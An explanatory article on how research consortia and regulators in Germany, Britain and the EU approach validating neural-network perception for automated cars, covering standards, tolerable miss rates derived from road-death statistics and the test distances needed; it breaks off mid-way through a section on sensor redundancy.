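# Validating AI-based functions for highly automated driving: the open issues found by research consortia

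## What has to be validated, and who has worked on it

In highly automated driving, a technical system performs the whole driving task within stated limits and no human has to watch the road. On the usual scale, set by the engineers' association SAE International, a Level 3 car drives itself but may require the driver to take over at any time, while a Level 4 car needs no such fallback within its limits. Bosch's *German industry proposes new development standard for safe automated driving* reports that authorities have already approved Level 3 systems for motorways and a Level 4 system for driverless parking. It describes city traffic, with its pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views, as one of the biggest remaining challenges.

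Highly automated cars depend on learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually with a deep neural network, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The most important of these is perception, which turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. If perception leaves a person out of that description, the rest of the car gets no signal to brake for them. Validation means showing that a function is safe enough for its real use. Since 2019, large consortia of carmakers, suppliers, institutes and test bodies have tried to work out how to do this for learned functions. Much of this work is publicly funded, and it is not finished. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) surveys research, standards and regulation and concludes that current methods cannot deal with the problems inherent in AI systems.

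### From a camera image to the brake

A car is driving at 50 km/h in a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans. The car's camera delivers perhaps thirty images a second. Each image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and nothing in it marks a person. According to AIthena's *Trustworthy Perception Systems for CCAM*, perception software has to extract from the image which objects are present, how far away they are and what class they belong to. (CCAM stands for cooperative, connected and automated mobility, the European Union's term for the field.) For each object, the software's neural network outputs a rectangular box, a category such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* defines confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct.

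Someone then has to decide how confident the detector must be for a detection to count. A high threshold leads to more misses, where the detector fails to detect a relevant object. A low threshold leads to more false alarms, where it detects an object that isn't there, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

Software then combines the boxes with data from other sensors, such as lidar (distance measurement by laser), and links them from image to image to work out the pedestrian's position and speed. A prediction module estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. A planning module chooses a manoeuvre, in this case braking, and a controller turns the chosen deceleration into brake pressure. *Beyond Validation AI*, a research programme at the technical university in Ingolstadt (THI), follows the same chain from perception through prediction to manoeuvre planning.

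Most functions at the start of this chain are learned. Müller argues in *The GAP Between AI Development and Automotive Safety Criteria* that city scenes are too complex for hand-written rules, especially where software has to interpret a scene. Prediction also relies increasingly on neural networks, and some developers train an end-to-end system, a single architecture that covers the entire driving task. Such a system is harder to validate in one respect, because it need not produce a list of pedestrians that a tester could compare with those on the street. Brake control, at the end of the chain, is usually conventional software, which the industry knows how to check.

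Most of the work on learned functions uses pedestrian detection as its example. The German project KI Absicherung narrowed this to detection in single camera or lidar frames, as Schwalbe (2023) describes in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*. This simplification makes the problem tractable but ignores whether the function misses a pedestrian in several consecutive frames, which matters on the road. At 50 km/h and thirty frames a second, the car moves just under half a metre between frames, so one missed frame is close to harmless, but over twenty missed frames in a row it travels more than nine metres.

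### Training in place of a specification

To build a detector, engineers collect images in which people or software have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The network itself is a very long formula, f(x; w), which turns an image x into boxes. Its behaviour depends on the weights w, of which there are often many millions. At the start the weights are random, or come from earlier training on some general image task, and the boxes are useless. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output for an image lies from the correct label y, and training is the search for weights that make the average loss over all N training images small:

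L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images. Afterward, the engineers freeze the weights and measure performance on test images they kept out of the training.

Because L is an average, if half-hidden children appear in only a handful of images out of a million, a trained detector can miss all of them while barely raising L. Test scores have the same problem. Fraunhofer warns that a single averaged metric reveals little, if anything, about a model's weak points. In an invented example, a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them half-hidden children, and the detector misses 60 of those children and 40 of the other pedestrians. It detects 99 percent of all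 pedestrians but only 40 percent of the half-hidden children.

A specification for ordinary brake software might require full braking pressure within a set number of milliseconds of a certain signal. A programmer writes the lines that do this, and a reviewer can find them. But nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels from every angle and in all weather, so engineers train a network instead. No line in the detector corresponds to "child" or "umbrella", and the data is the closest thing to a specification. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the network's architecture and training data contain the makers' assumptions about the system, and the test data contains their assumptions about where it may operate. This means a team cannot validate a general-purpose network once and reuse the proof, because fine-tuning, the further training that fits the network to a particular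 task, changes its weights and therefore the behaviour that was validated.

Reading the weights does not help much either. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, trace the difficulty to the property that makes networks useful. A strongly nonlinear formula with enough parameters can approximate almost any relation between input and output, but its output can also change sharply when the input changes only a little. They also think that people blame the network for too much of the uncertainty, much of which comes from the open world in which the car drives. A system built entirely from hand-written rules would also meet situations that its developers had not foreseen. The issues they consider specific to AI are the adequacy of the datasets and the behaviour of the trained model. This distinction is useful in practice because making a network easier to explain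 will not correct a poor description of the streets where the car drives.

Verification is the narrower check, and tests whether a function meets its written specification. Validation tests whether the function works in real use, and a function that passes verification can still fail it. Fraunhofer suggests limits that the makers of a pedestrian detector might set, covering people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half concealed. A detector that finds every such person passes verification. But a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 62 metres to stop, assuming half a second for computing and brake response and firm braking at 8 m/s². If the detector first reports a person at 50 metres, the car hits them at about 50 km/h. A man lying in the road after a fall may rise less than 50 centimetres above it, so the specification would not cover him if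 "tall" means height above the road.

### Two standards and one missed pedestrian

The car industry has separate standards for equipment that fails and for equipment that works but is not good enough.

ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults. Müller summarises its scope as systematic errors in hardware and software, such as a programming mistake, and random hardware failures, such as a flipped memory cell. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with danger from a function that works as designed but is still inadequate because the sensor has limited range or the algorithm has limited performance. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

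In the example of the pedestrian between the vans, the network misses the figure in the dark coat because it assigns a confidence of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. The camera and processor work correctly, and the software runs as released. Since no fault caused the miss, it falls under ISO 21448. If a flipped bit had corrupted one of the network's weights and caused the same miss, ISO 26262 would apply.

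Müller says that ISO 26262 alone cannot guarantee the desired safety level for AI-based functions, and that the analyses in the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, suit them only to a limited extent. His slides refer to the preliminary version of ISO 21448, and ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. The consortia started work before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, and some of them contributed to it.

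### The consortia

Germany has had two lines of projects, both started by the carmakers' association VDA or by the federal economics ministry, which paid a large part of the cost. One line concerns the automated car as a whole. It began in January 2016 with PEGASUS, which brought together five carmakers, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the test organisation TÜV SÜD and others, and took about 149 person-years. PEGASUS examined how to test and release a Level 3 function for motorways. Within it, the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) studied how well drivers take back the wheel. BASt's *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods* describes the goal as a procedure that would allow automated driving to be introduced rapidly. The successor project, Verification and Validation Methods (VVM), was led by BMW and Bosch. It extended the approach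 from motorways to urban intersections and from Level 3 to Levels 4 and 5, according to *V&V Methods* from ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University. The *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) includes "How safe is safe enough?" among the questions for VVM.

The other line of work concerns the learned function inside the car. Volkswagen led the KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") project, with the Fraunhofer institute IAIS as deputy. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the project started from the question of whether AI is demonstrably safe enough for road traffic at all. One group built pedestrian detectors, another generated synthetic data (computer-made images that come with their labels), a third assembled methods for finding and reducing weaknesses, and a fourth tried to build a safety argument from the results. A fifth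 managed the project and dealt with standards bodies and certification authorities. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) credits the project with an industry consensus on method, but IAIS was judging a project it took part in, and such a consensus is a narrower achievement than a detector approved for the road.

Its successor, Safe AI Engineering, is still running. The partners continue to use the pedestrian detector and are working through three use cases of increasing complexity. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project extends the aim to the function's entire life, including monitoring after release. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) names the software company DXC Luxoft and DLR itself as joint leaders. The partners include BASt and TÜV AI.Lab, so a public body and a testing organisation are helping to develop the method.

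Two European projects overlap with this work. SUNRISE set out to build a common framework for safety testing, including a federation of European databases of scenarios (described sequences of traffic events that testers can replay or vary). *Safety Assurance Framework for CCAM technologies*, on the EU's research portal CORDIS, says the framework is needed because test driving alone cannot validate higher levels of automation and certification initiatives have no harmonised approach. The use cases in ERTICO's *SUNRISE* range from urban intersections to the automated parking of freight vehicles. The second project, AITHENA, aimed to help passengers and road authorities understand why the car decides as it does. In CORDIS's *Self-driving technologies need user-friendly AI*, its coordinator, Oihana Otaegui of the Spanish research centre Vicomtech, compares AI to a black box in which "information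 goes in, and a decision comes out". Understanding the car's decisions is not enough to prove it safe, but the project's perception use case pursues both aims. It combines several kinds of sensor so that pedestrian detection can serve in a safety-critical role. *AIthena* lists the partners and dates.

| Project | Duration | Partners | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | January 2016 – June 2019 | 17 | €34.5 million, of which €16.3 million public | BASt, PEGASUS |
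| VVM | July 2019 – 2023 | 23 or 21 | – | ika, Bosch |
| KI Absicherung | July 2019 – June 2022 | 24 | €41 million, of which €19.2 million public | Fraunhofer IAIS |
| SUNRISE | September 2022 – August 2025 | 21 plus 2 | €13.5 million | ERTICO |
| AITHENA | November 2022 – October 2025 | 17 | – | AIthena |
| Safe AI Engineering | March 2025 – February 2028 | 24 | €34.5 million | Fraunhofer IKS |

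Partner counts differ with who is counting. KI Absicherung comes to 28 if one adds three outside technology firms and the project manager.

Companies that compete for the same customers share this work because a proof of safety is of little use until somebody outside the company accepts it. If every carmaker invents its own, authorities have to judge each from scratch. EARPA's *Project Safety assurance framework for connected, automated mobility systems* reports that stakeholders broadly agree on testing by scenario, but that their separate efforts still end in "silo solutions". Companies also have a legal reason to cooperate. Product rules typically require development in line with the state of the art, as Nolte and colleagues point out, and a company that has to define the state of the art alone is in a weak position. The projects are therefore "pre-competitive", meaning that the partners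 share methods and keep their products to themselves. Bosch presents VVM's result as the first to offer all carmakers the same structures for checking automated driving in cities, but adds that the authorities have yet to approve the approach.

### The steps of validation

A validation team meets the problem in roughly the following order, and each step has a question that nobody has fully answered.

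1. Set a tolerable error rate, the highest frequency of dangerous errors that the safety goal allows. How much safer than a human driver must the car be, and what does this imply for a single detector?
2. Test whether the function stays below that rate. Errors this rare hardly ever turn up in a test that anyone can afford; a Daimler manager in TaaS News' *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project* spoke of billions of test kilometres.
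3. Specify the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system) and the data that represent it. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), by a German competence cluster for transport safety, leaves open how to tell whether a database contains every object that matters. A database that labels people only as "pedestrian" hides the difference between an adult at the kerb and a child running after a ball.
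4. Find the network's weaknesses. Networks tend to report high confidence even for inputs unlike anything in their training data, and SafeTRANS counts reliable confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together as an unsolved problem.
5. Relate perception errors to collisions. Developers score a detector by how well its output overlaps with the labels, while an assessor needs to know whether the car finds everyone it might hit early enough, and no accepted conversion exists between the two.
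6. Build the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How far should an assessor trust an argument whose evidence is mostly statistical?
7. Watch the function in service and validate it again when the world or the software changes. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes a monitor that checks perception while the car drives. On the road there are no labels to check against, so the monitor can be wrong as well.

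## Setting the tolerable error rate when lives are at stake

In 2017, an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry said automated driving systems should be approved only if they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human drivers, "in the sense of a positive risk balance". This balance compares total harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a year on certain roads and automated cars would kill 90. The balance would be positive even if some of those 90 were people whom any human driver would have seen and braked for.

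The commission's condition gives a direction but no number, and a team that wants to release a pedestrian detector has to know how often it may miss someone. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, work from this condition towards a figure for perception. They have to make several choices that no authority has made, including which human driver the car should match, a question Britain has debated for years.

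### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the government publish its own standard.

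The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim is close to Germany's positive risk balance. The comparison with careful and competent drivers is stricter, since average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. When MPs examined the bill, a minister said that it set out the principles "in the abstract" and that consultation would settle what they meant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024).

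In June 2026, the Department for Transport published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act would permit a standard above "careful and competent", but the department chose one "equivalent" to it. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The planned UN regulation uses almost the same words, and the department expects that asking for more would delay cars that could make the roads safer.

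The department describes a careful and competent driver by how they behave. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Examiners judge learner drivers in much the same way, and the British agencies for driving tests and vehicle certification have adapted the examiners' framework to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

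Some people had asked for a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the department decided against it. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met such a target, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The figures would also come too late, because the transport secretary has to authorise a vehicle before it has driven enough to produce any.

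These are good reasons not to make collision statistics the entry test. However, the department also assumes that a car that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one, which is less certain for a learned function. A driving test for humans can be short because the examiner can assume, for example, that someone who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will also brake for one in a dark coat or one carrying an umbrella. The examiner cannot assume this of a neural network, and an hour's drive will almost never reveal that it misses one pedestrian in 100,000.

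The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The technology trade association techUK prefers behaviours to numerical targets but wants more guidance on how to apply them. Parliament must approve the final text, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The text was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, according to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister said the government plans to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the American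 regulator NHTSA is also moving towards "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them.

### From road deaths to missed pedestrians

Accident statistics can give the developer of a pedestrian detector an error rate to aim for, which a list of behaviours does not. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, 3,046 people died on German roads, or one for every 250 million kilometres driven (4.0 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre).

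Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will expect robots to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans do. With a factor of 10, automated cars may cause at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre. Perception cannot use this whole budget, because planning errors and brake failures can also kill people. Gottschalk and colleagues reserve between a tenth and a half of the budget for perception. Half would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre, or one death in five billion kilometres.

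To turn this into a requirement for the detector, its developers also have to know how often a miss would matter. Assume, purely for illustration, that once every 10 kilometres the car meets a pedestrian whom it would kill if the detector missed her. The tolerable miss rate is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, or one miss in 500 million encounters. In general:

m = (h / k) · s · d

Here m is the tolerable miss rate per encounter, h is the number of deaths per kilometre with human drivers, and k is the factor by which the automated car has to be safer. The variable s is perception's share of the budget, and d is the average distance in kilometres between encounters in which a miss would kill. The table shows how m changes with the choices, with d fixed at 10 kilometres. The last column gives the number of deaths that perception errors would have caused in 2019 if automated cars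 had driven all of Germany's roughly 760 billion kilometres that year.

| Assumptions | Deaths per km allowed to perception | Tolerable misses per encounter | Deaths per year in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers (k = 1), half the budget | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1,500 |
| 10 times safer, half the budget | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 150 |
| 100 times safer, a tenth of the budget | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 |
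| The same, with a human benchmark ten times better | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |

For the upper bound in the bottom row, Gottschalk and colleagues multiply the 250 million kilometres per death by ten. They point out that the original figure understates how far the average driver travels before causing a fatal accident, partly because one accident often kills several people, but they do not know by how much. They call the factor of ten "ad hoc", as they do their values of k and s. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 5,000, although both start from the same death rate.

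The distance d matters just as much, and it depends on where the car drives. On a motorway, the car might meet a pedestrian in its path once in 100,000 kilometres. With the other values as in the second row, the tolerable miss rate would then be one pedestrian in 50,000. In a busy shopping street, with an encounter every 100 metres, it would be one in 50 billion. The formula is too lenient in that it gives the whole of perception's error budget to missed pedestrians and leaves nothing for cyclists or a lorry stopped in the lane. It is also too strict in that it treats every miss as fatal, although many low-speed collisions cause only injuries.

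### Which driver, and on which roads?

The rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres is an average over all German roads; on motorways, the rate was 1.1. A motorway system that caused 2 deaths per billion kilometres would have half the national rate but still be almost twice as deadly as human drivers on motorways. A maker who benchmarks a motorway system against the national rate therefore tolerates more than three times as many deaths per kilometre as it should.

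Under the tenth principle of the British draft, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances, and the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. This is a sensible description of a careful driver, but the death rate for such drivers is difficult to estimate. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 5 percent of all kilometres and caused 40 percent of all deaths, the remaining drivers would cause 60 percent of the deaths over 95 percent of the distance. Their rate would be about 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres instead of 4.0. These shares are invented, and the real ones are hard to find because crash records do not show how many kilometres people drive while looking at a phone without crashing.

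One of the Law Commissions' options, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, is an even harder benchmark. Read literally, it sets h to zero for every accident that is the car's fault, which no learned function with a known error rate could meet.

The benchmark also changes over time. Gottschalk and colleagues note that road deaths have been falling, so they think it isn't enough to reproduce today's level of safety. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65 percent by 2035, measured against the years 2022 to 2024. If deaths per kilometre fell by as much, a car that only matched the human drivers of 2022 to 2024 would be nearly three times as deadly as the drivers around it in 2035. The second aim of the British Act, roads that are safer than they would otherwise be, accounts for such a decline, unlike a fixed number taken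 from the 2019 statistics.

### Deaths or injuries, and whose?

Gottschalk and colleagues count deaths because they regard preventing loss of life as the most important safety requirement. Injuries are more practical to measure. Germany had 509 injuries per billion kilometres in 2019, over a hundred times the number of deaths, so a comparison based on injuries needs roughly a hundredth of the data.

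By June 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had driven over 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) without a human driver in the five areas it analysed. At the German rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than two deaths over that distance, far too few for a comparison. But Waymo's own analysis, as quoted in PJ Media's *‘Good! I Can Drive Again’* (2026), counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes where about 1,025 were expected, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

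Injuries can stand in for deaths only if the automated car's crashes are about as severe as human ones. A car that never bumps into the vehicle in front but occasionally drives into a pedestrian at full speed would cause far fewer injuries than human drivers and might still kill more people. Waymo claims an even larger reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent, than for injuries overall, which suggests that its crashes are less severe than human ones. Developers of another system could not assume the same, and neither the commission's condition nor the British standard specifies how many injuries count as much as one death.

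A system with a good average safety record can also fail repeatedly in one specific way. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the company had recalled 3,900 cars in June because of a software problem that could lead them into closed construction zones. These events do not contradict Waymo's figures, and its overall effect on safety may well be positive, but the Californian authority evidently did not consider that sufficient.

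The average also does not show who bears the risk. For example, if 60 of every 100 people killed on the road are in cars and 40 are on foot or on bicycles, an automated fleet could reduce deaths in cars to 20 but increase the others to 60. It would save 20 lives overall, so its risk balance would be positive, but deaths among people who never chose to get into an automated car would rise by half. The sixth British principle is meant to prevent this. It calls for better safety for all and no "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" still allows some increase, and the draft does not specify how much.

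Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the firm asked for a stronger duty that would require cars to take active steps to reduce risk. It also objected that the seventh principle, which tells cars to "be considerate around" vulnerable people, sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. In the 2024 debate, the minister conceded that automated vehicles probably could not yet tell a blind pedestrian from a sighted one.

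To protect each group, a detector needs a separate tolerable miss rate for each one. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5 percent of encounters and the detector misses them at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If it misses everyone else at a little over 1 × 10⁻⁹, the average is still 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the detector passes, although it is almost twenty times as likely to miss a wheelchair user. Separate rates would reveal this difference, but somebody has to decide which groups to distinguish, and each additional group needs its own test data.

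### How many times safer?

The ethics commission's condition is met once automated cars do less harm than human drivers. The factor of 10 to 100 comes from Gottschalk and colleagues, who offer it "without deeper ethical or scientific justification" and ask for research and political debate. They note that even with a factor of 100, automated cars would kill about 30 people a year in Germany, while lightning, a risk that people generally accept, kills about four. This comparison is less helpful than it looks because the 30 deaths would replace some 3,000, whereas lightning deaths come on top of all others.

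Requiring a high safety factor can lead to more deaths if it delays the cars. Suppose cars twice as safe as human drivers could take over a tenth of German traffic today. Based on 2019 figures, they would save about 150 lives a year. If regulators instead waited five years for cars ten times as safe as human drivers, about 760 people whom the early cars would have saved would die. The better cars would save about 270 lives a year, roughly 120 more than the early ones, so it would take a little over six years to make up for the wait. If the makers could have improved the early cars just as much during those five years, the wait would never make up for the lives lost. Several respondents to a British call for evidence in 2025 made this argument in general terms, and the department cites the risk of delay as a reason for its choice.

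The calculation assumes that regulators know the first cars are twice as safe as human drivers, but they do not know this before release. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, a car that appears twice as safe may be more dangerous than a human driver. A car that appears ten times as safe would still be more than three times as safe in the worst case. Part of any required safety factor is therefore a margin for error, which could shrink as evidence accumulates. Public support for automated cars also matters, and the consultancy DG Cities, whose survey the department cites, found that raising the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase it.

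### Dividing the budget

Even a team with an agreed value for k would have to divide the tolerable error rate among the car's components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. The team starts with a target for the complete safety function, which it can derive from a positive risk balance or take from existing safety standards. Those standards rest on a different principle, minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new technology must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die. The team then uses a fault tree to work out how much each component may contribute.

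A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough, their probabilities roughly add up, so the components have to share the tolerable failure rate. If perception is allotted half, then prediction, planning, brakes and computer hardware share the rest. When an accident requires two independent failures at once, their probabilities multiply, so each component may fail much more often. For example, if a car hits a pedestrian only when its camera detector and its lidar detector both miss her, each may miss about one in 22,000 encounters instead of one in 500 million. This allowance shrinks the more often both detectors miss the same people, and experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that neural networks often make their errors together.

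Kläs and colleagues illustrate the result with a component that recognises stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning may be at most 0.002, or one in 500 signs. They chose this figure for a simplified example and did not derive it from accident data. Still, it is a million times higher than the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for missed pedestrians, which shows how much a component's target depends on the rest of the car. A pedestrian detector that missed one person in 500 could be acceptable if the other sensors and checks caught all but one in a million of the people it missed, but someone would have to prove that they did.

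They want developers to meet the numerical target and also to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Without the second requirement, a team that had met a lenient target could leave a known weakness in place even if it were cheap to fix.

The standards give little help with the division. ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, does not use failure rates for software. It sorts hazards into classes by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, then recommends development methods for each class. ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but not well enough, requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard, but the developer has to find one.

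Safety engineers in the KI Absicherung project therefore approached the problem at the component level. They propose a contract for each learned function, setting out what the function guarantees and what can be assumed about the rest of the car. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague for such a contract, which needs limits on distance and concealment like those Fraunhofer suggests. In the engineers' example, the contract can include the assumptions that the quality of the camera image is known and that a later component checks the detector's results over time and against radar and lidar.

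No neural network will meet its guarantee every time, so the contract also needs a limit on how often the network may fail. The engineers suggest, for example, that the detector should be both correct and sufficiently confident, say above 70 percent, on 95 percent of inputs, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. The 95 percent is acceptable only if the detector and the later check together miss a pedestrian rarely enough, and to show this a team has to know the limits of both components.

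The example does not derive the 95 percent figure from the 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres. The engineers say that an acceptable level of remaining risk, one that society and the law would recognise, still has to be defined. Neither the German commission's condition nor the British draft contains a value for k, and the developer decides how much of the budget perception may use. Two carmakers could start from the same accident statistics, arrive at tolerable miss rates that differ by a factor of thousands, and both claim a positive risk balance.

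## Testing for errors that almost never happen

A team that wants cars ten times safer than human drivers, and allots half of the allowed risk to perception errors, has to show that these errors cause at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre, or one death in five billion kilometres. The most direct way is to drive the cars and count the deaths. This requires no theory of how the network works or judgment about which situations are dangerous, but the cars would have to drive an enormous distance.

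### Fifteen billion kilometres without a death

Let p be the probability that a perception error kills someone on any given kilometre. The car drives one kilometre without such a death with probability 1 − p, and N kilometres with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, assuming that each kilometre carries the same risk whatever happened on the others. For very small p, this is almost exactly e^(−pN).

The team wants a test that an unsafe car would rarely pass. It picks a small probability α, usually 5 percent, and drives far enough that a car exactly at the tolerable limit would finish without a death no more often than that:

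e^(−pN) ≤ α, so N ≥ −ln(α) / p

For α = 5 percent, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the required number of error-free trials is about 3/p (the rule of three). To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a tester must run it on 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. With p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre, the required test distance is about 15 billion kilometres, roughly what all drivers in Germany cover in a week. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need over 340 years.

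A car with an error rate at or above the tolerable limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, but this does not mean that a car that passes is 95 percent likely to be safe. Safe cars also often fail. A car with half the tolerable error rate has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a death, and one with a tenth of that limit still fails about one time in four. Allowing a single death makes safe cars more likely to pass, but raises the test distance to nearly 24 billion kilometres.

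Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the American research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 443 million kilometres) without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. The German distance is 34 times as long because Germany has a lower death rate, and because the German calculation requires a car ten times safer and allows perception only half of the remaining risk.

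No real car will have a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive in tests where some people die. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. If the rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. If it were only 5 percent lower, the test would take 215 billion miles.

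All these figures were calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate is uncertain and changes, so the real distances would be longer. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before release, and that some uncertainty may remain whatever other methods developers add.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing an improvement takes far less driving. The US had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and showing a 20 percent improvement on that rate would take 161 million miles, compared with 11 billion for deaths. A large commercial fleet has already driven the distance needed for injuries.

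### From kilometres to labelled images

A test drive without a death is weak evidence that the detector works, because it may have missed a pedestrian who stepped back in time, and the error would go unnoticed. Testing perception itself requires comparing the detector's output with what was in front of the car, so the images need labels.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images a test over 15 billion kilometres would need. Images taken less than a metre apart show almost the same scene, but the researchers assume that after ten metres it has changed enough to count as new evidence. That gives 100 images per kilometre, or 1.5 trillion in total. They also assume that a person needs at least five minutes to draw the bounding boxes on one image and earns the German minimum wage of 2019. Labelling would then cost about 0.78 euros per image and 1.16 trillion euros in total,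 compared with a German economic output of 3.5 trillion euros that year. At 1,600 working hours a year, it would take about 78 million person-years.

This is the best case. The worst case requires an image for every metre, a car a hundred times safer than a human benchmark that is itself ten times better, and 90 minutes to label each image in full detail. That would take 23,000 trillion images and cost over 500,000 trillion euros. Even the cheapest combination is unaffordable, and the difference between the two cases comes almost entirely from unsettled assumptions.

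Most of those images would show nobody in danger. If, as in the earlier example, the car meets a pedestrian once every 10 kilometres who would die if it failed to detect them, then one image in a thousand matters. Labelling one image for each such encounter would mean labelling 1.5 billion images at a cost of 1.2 billion euros, which is large but not absurd. Gottschalk and colleagues reject this shortcut. They note that cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that a human would have considered harmless, so a team that labels only the images that look dangerous is assuming it can recognise danger. They leave open whether someone will develop a reliable way to separate dangerous situations from harmless ones. Even with such a method, the cars would have to drive the 15 billion kilometres to collect the encounters.

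### Two chances to see the pedestrian

The usual way out is redundancy, as in the earlier example of a camera network and a lidar network that must both miss a pedestrian before the car hits her. If each network fails with probability p on a given kilometre and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

p_system = p · p = p²

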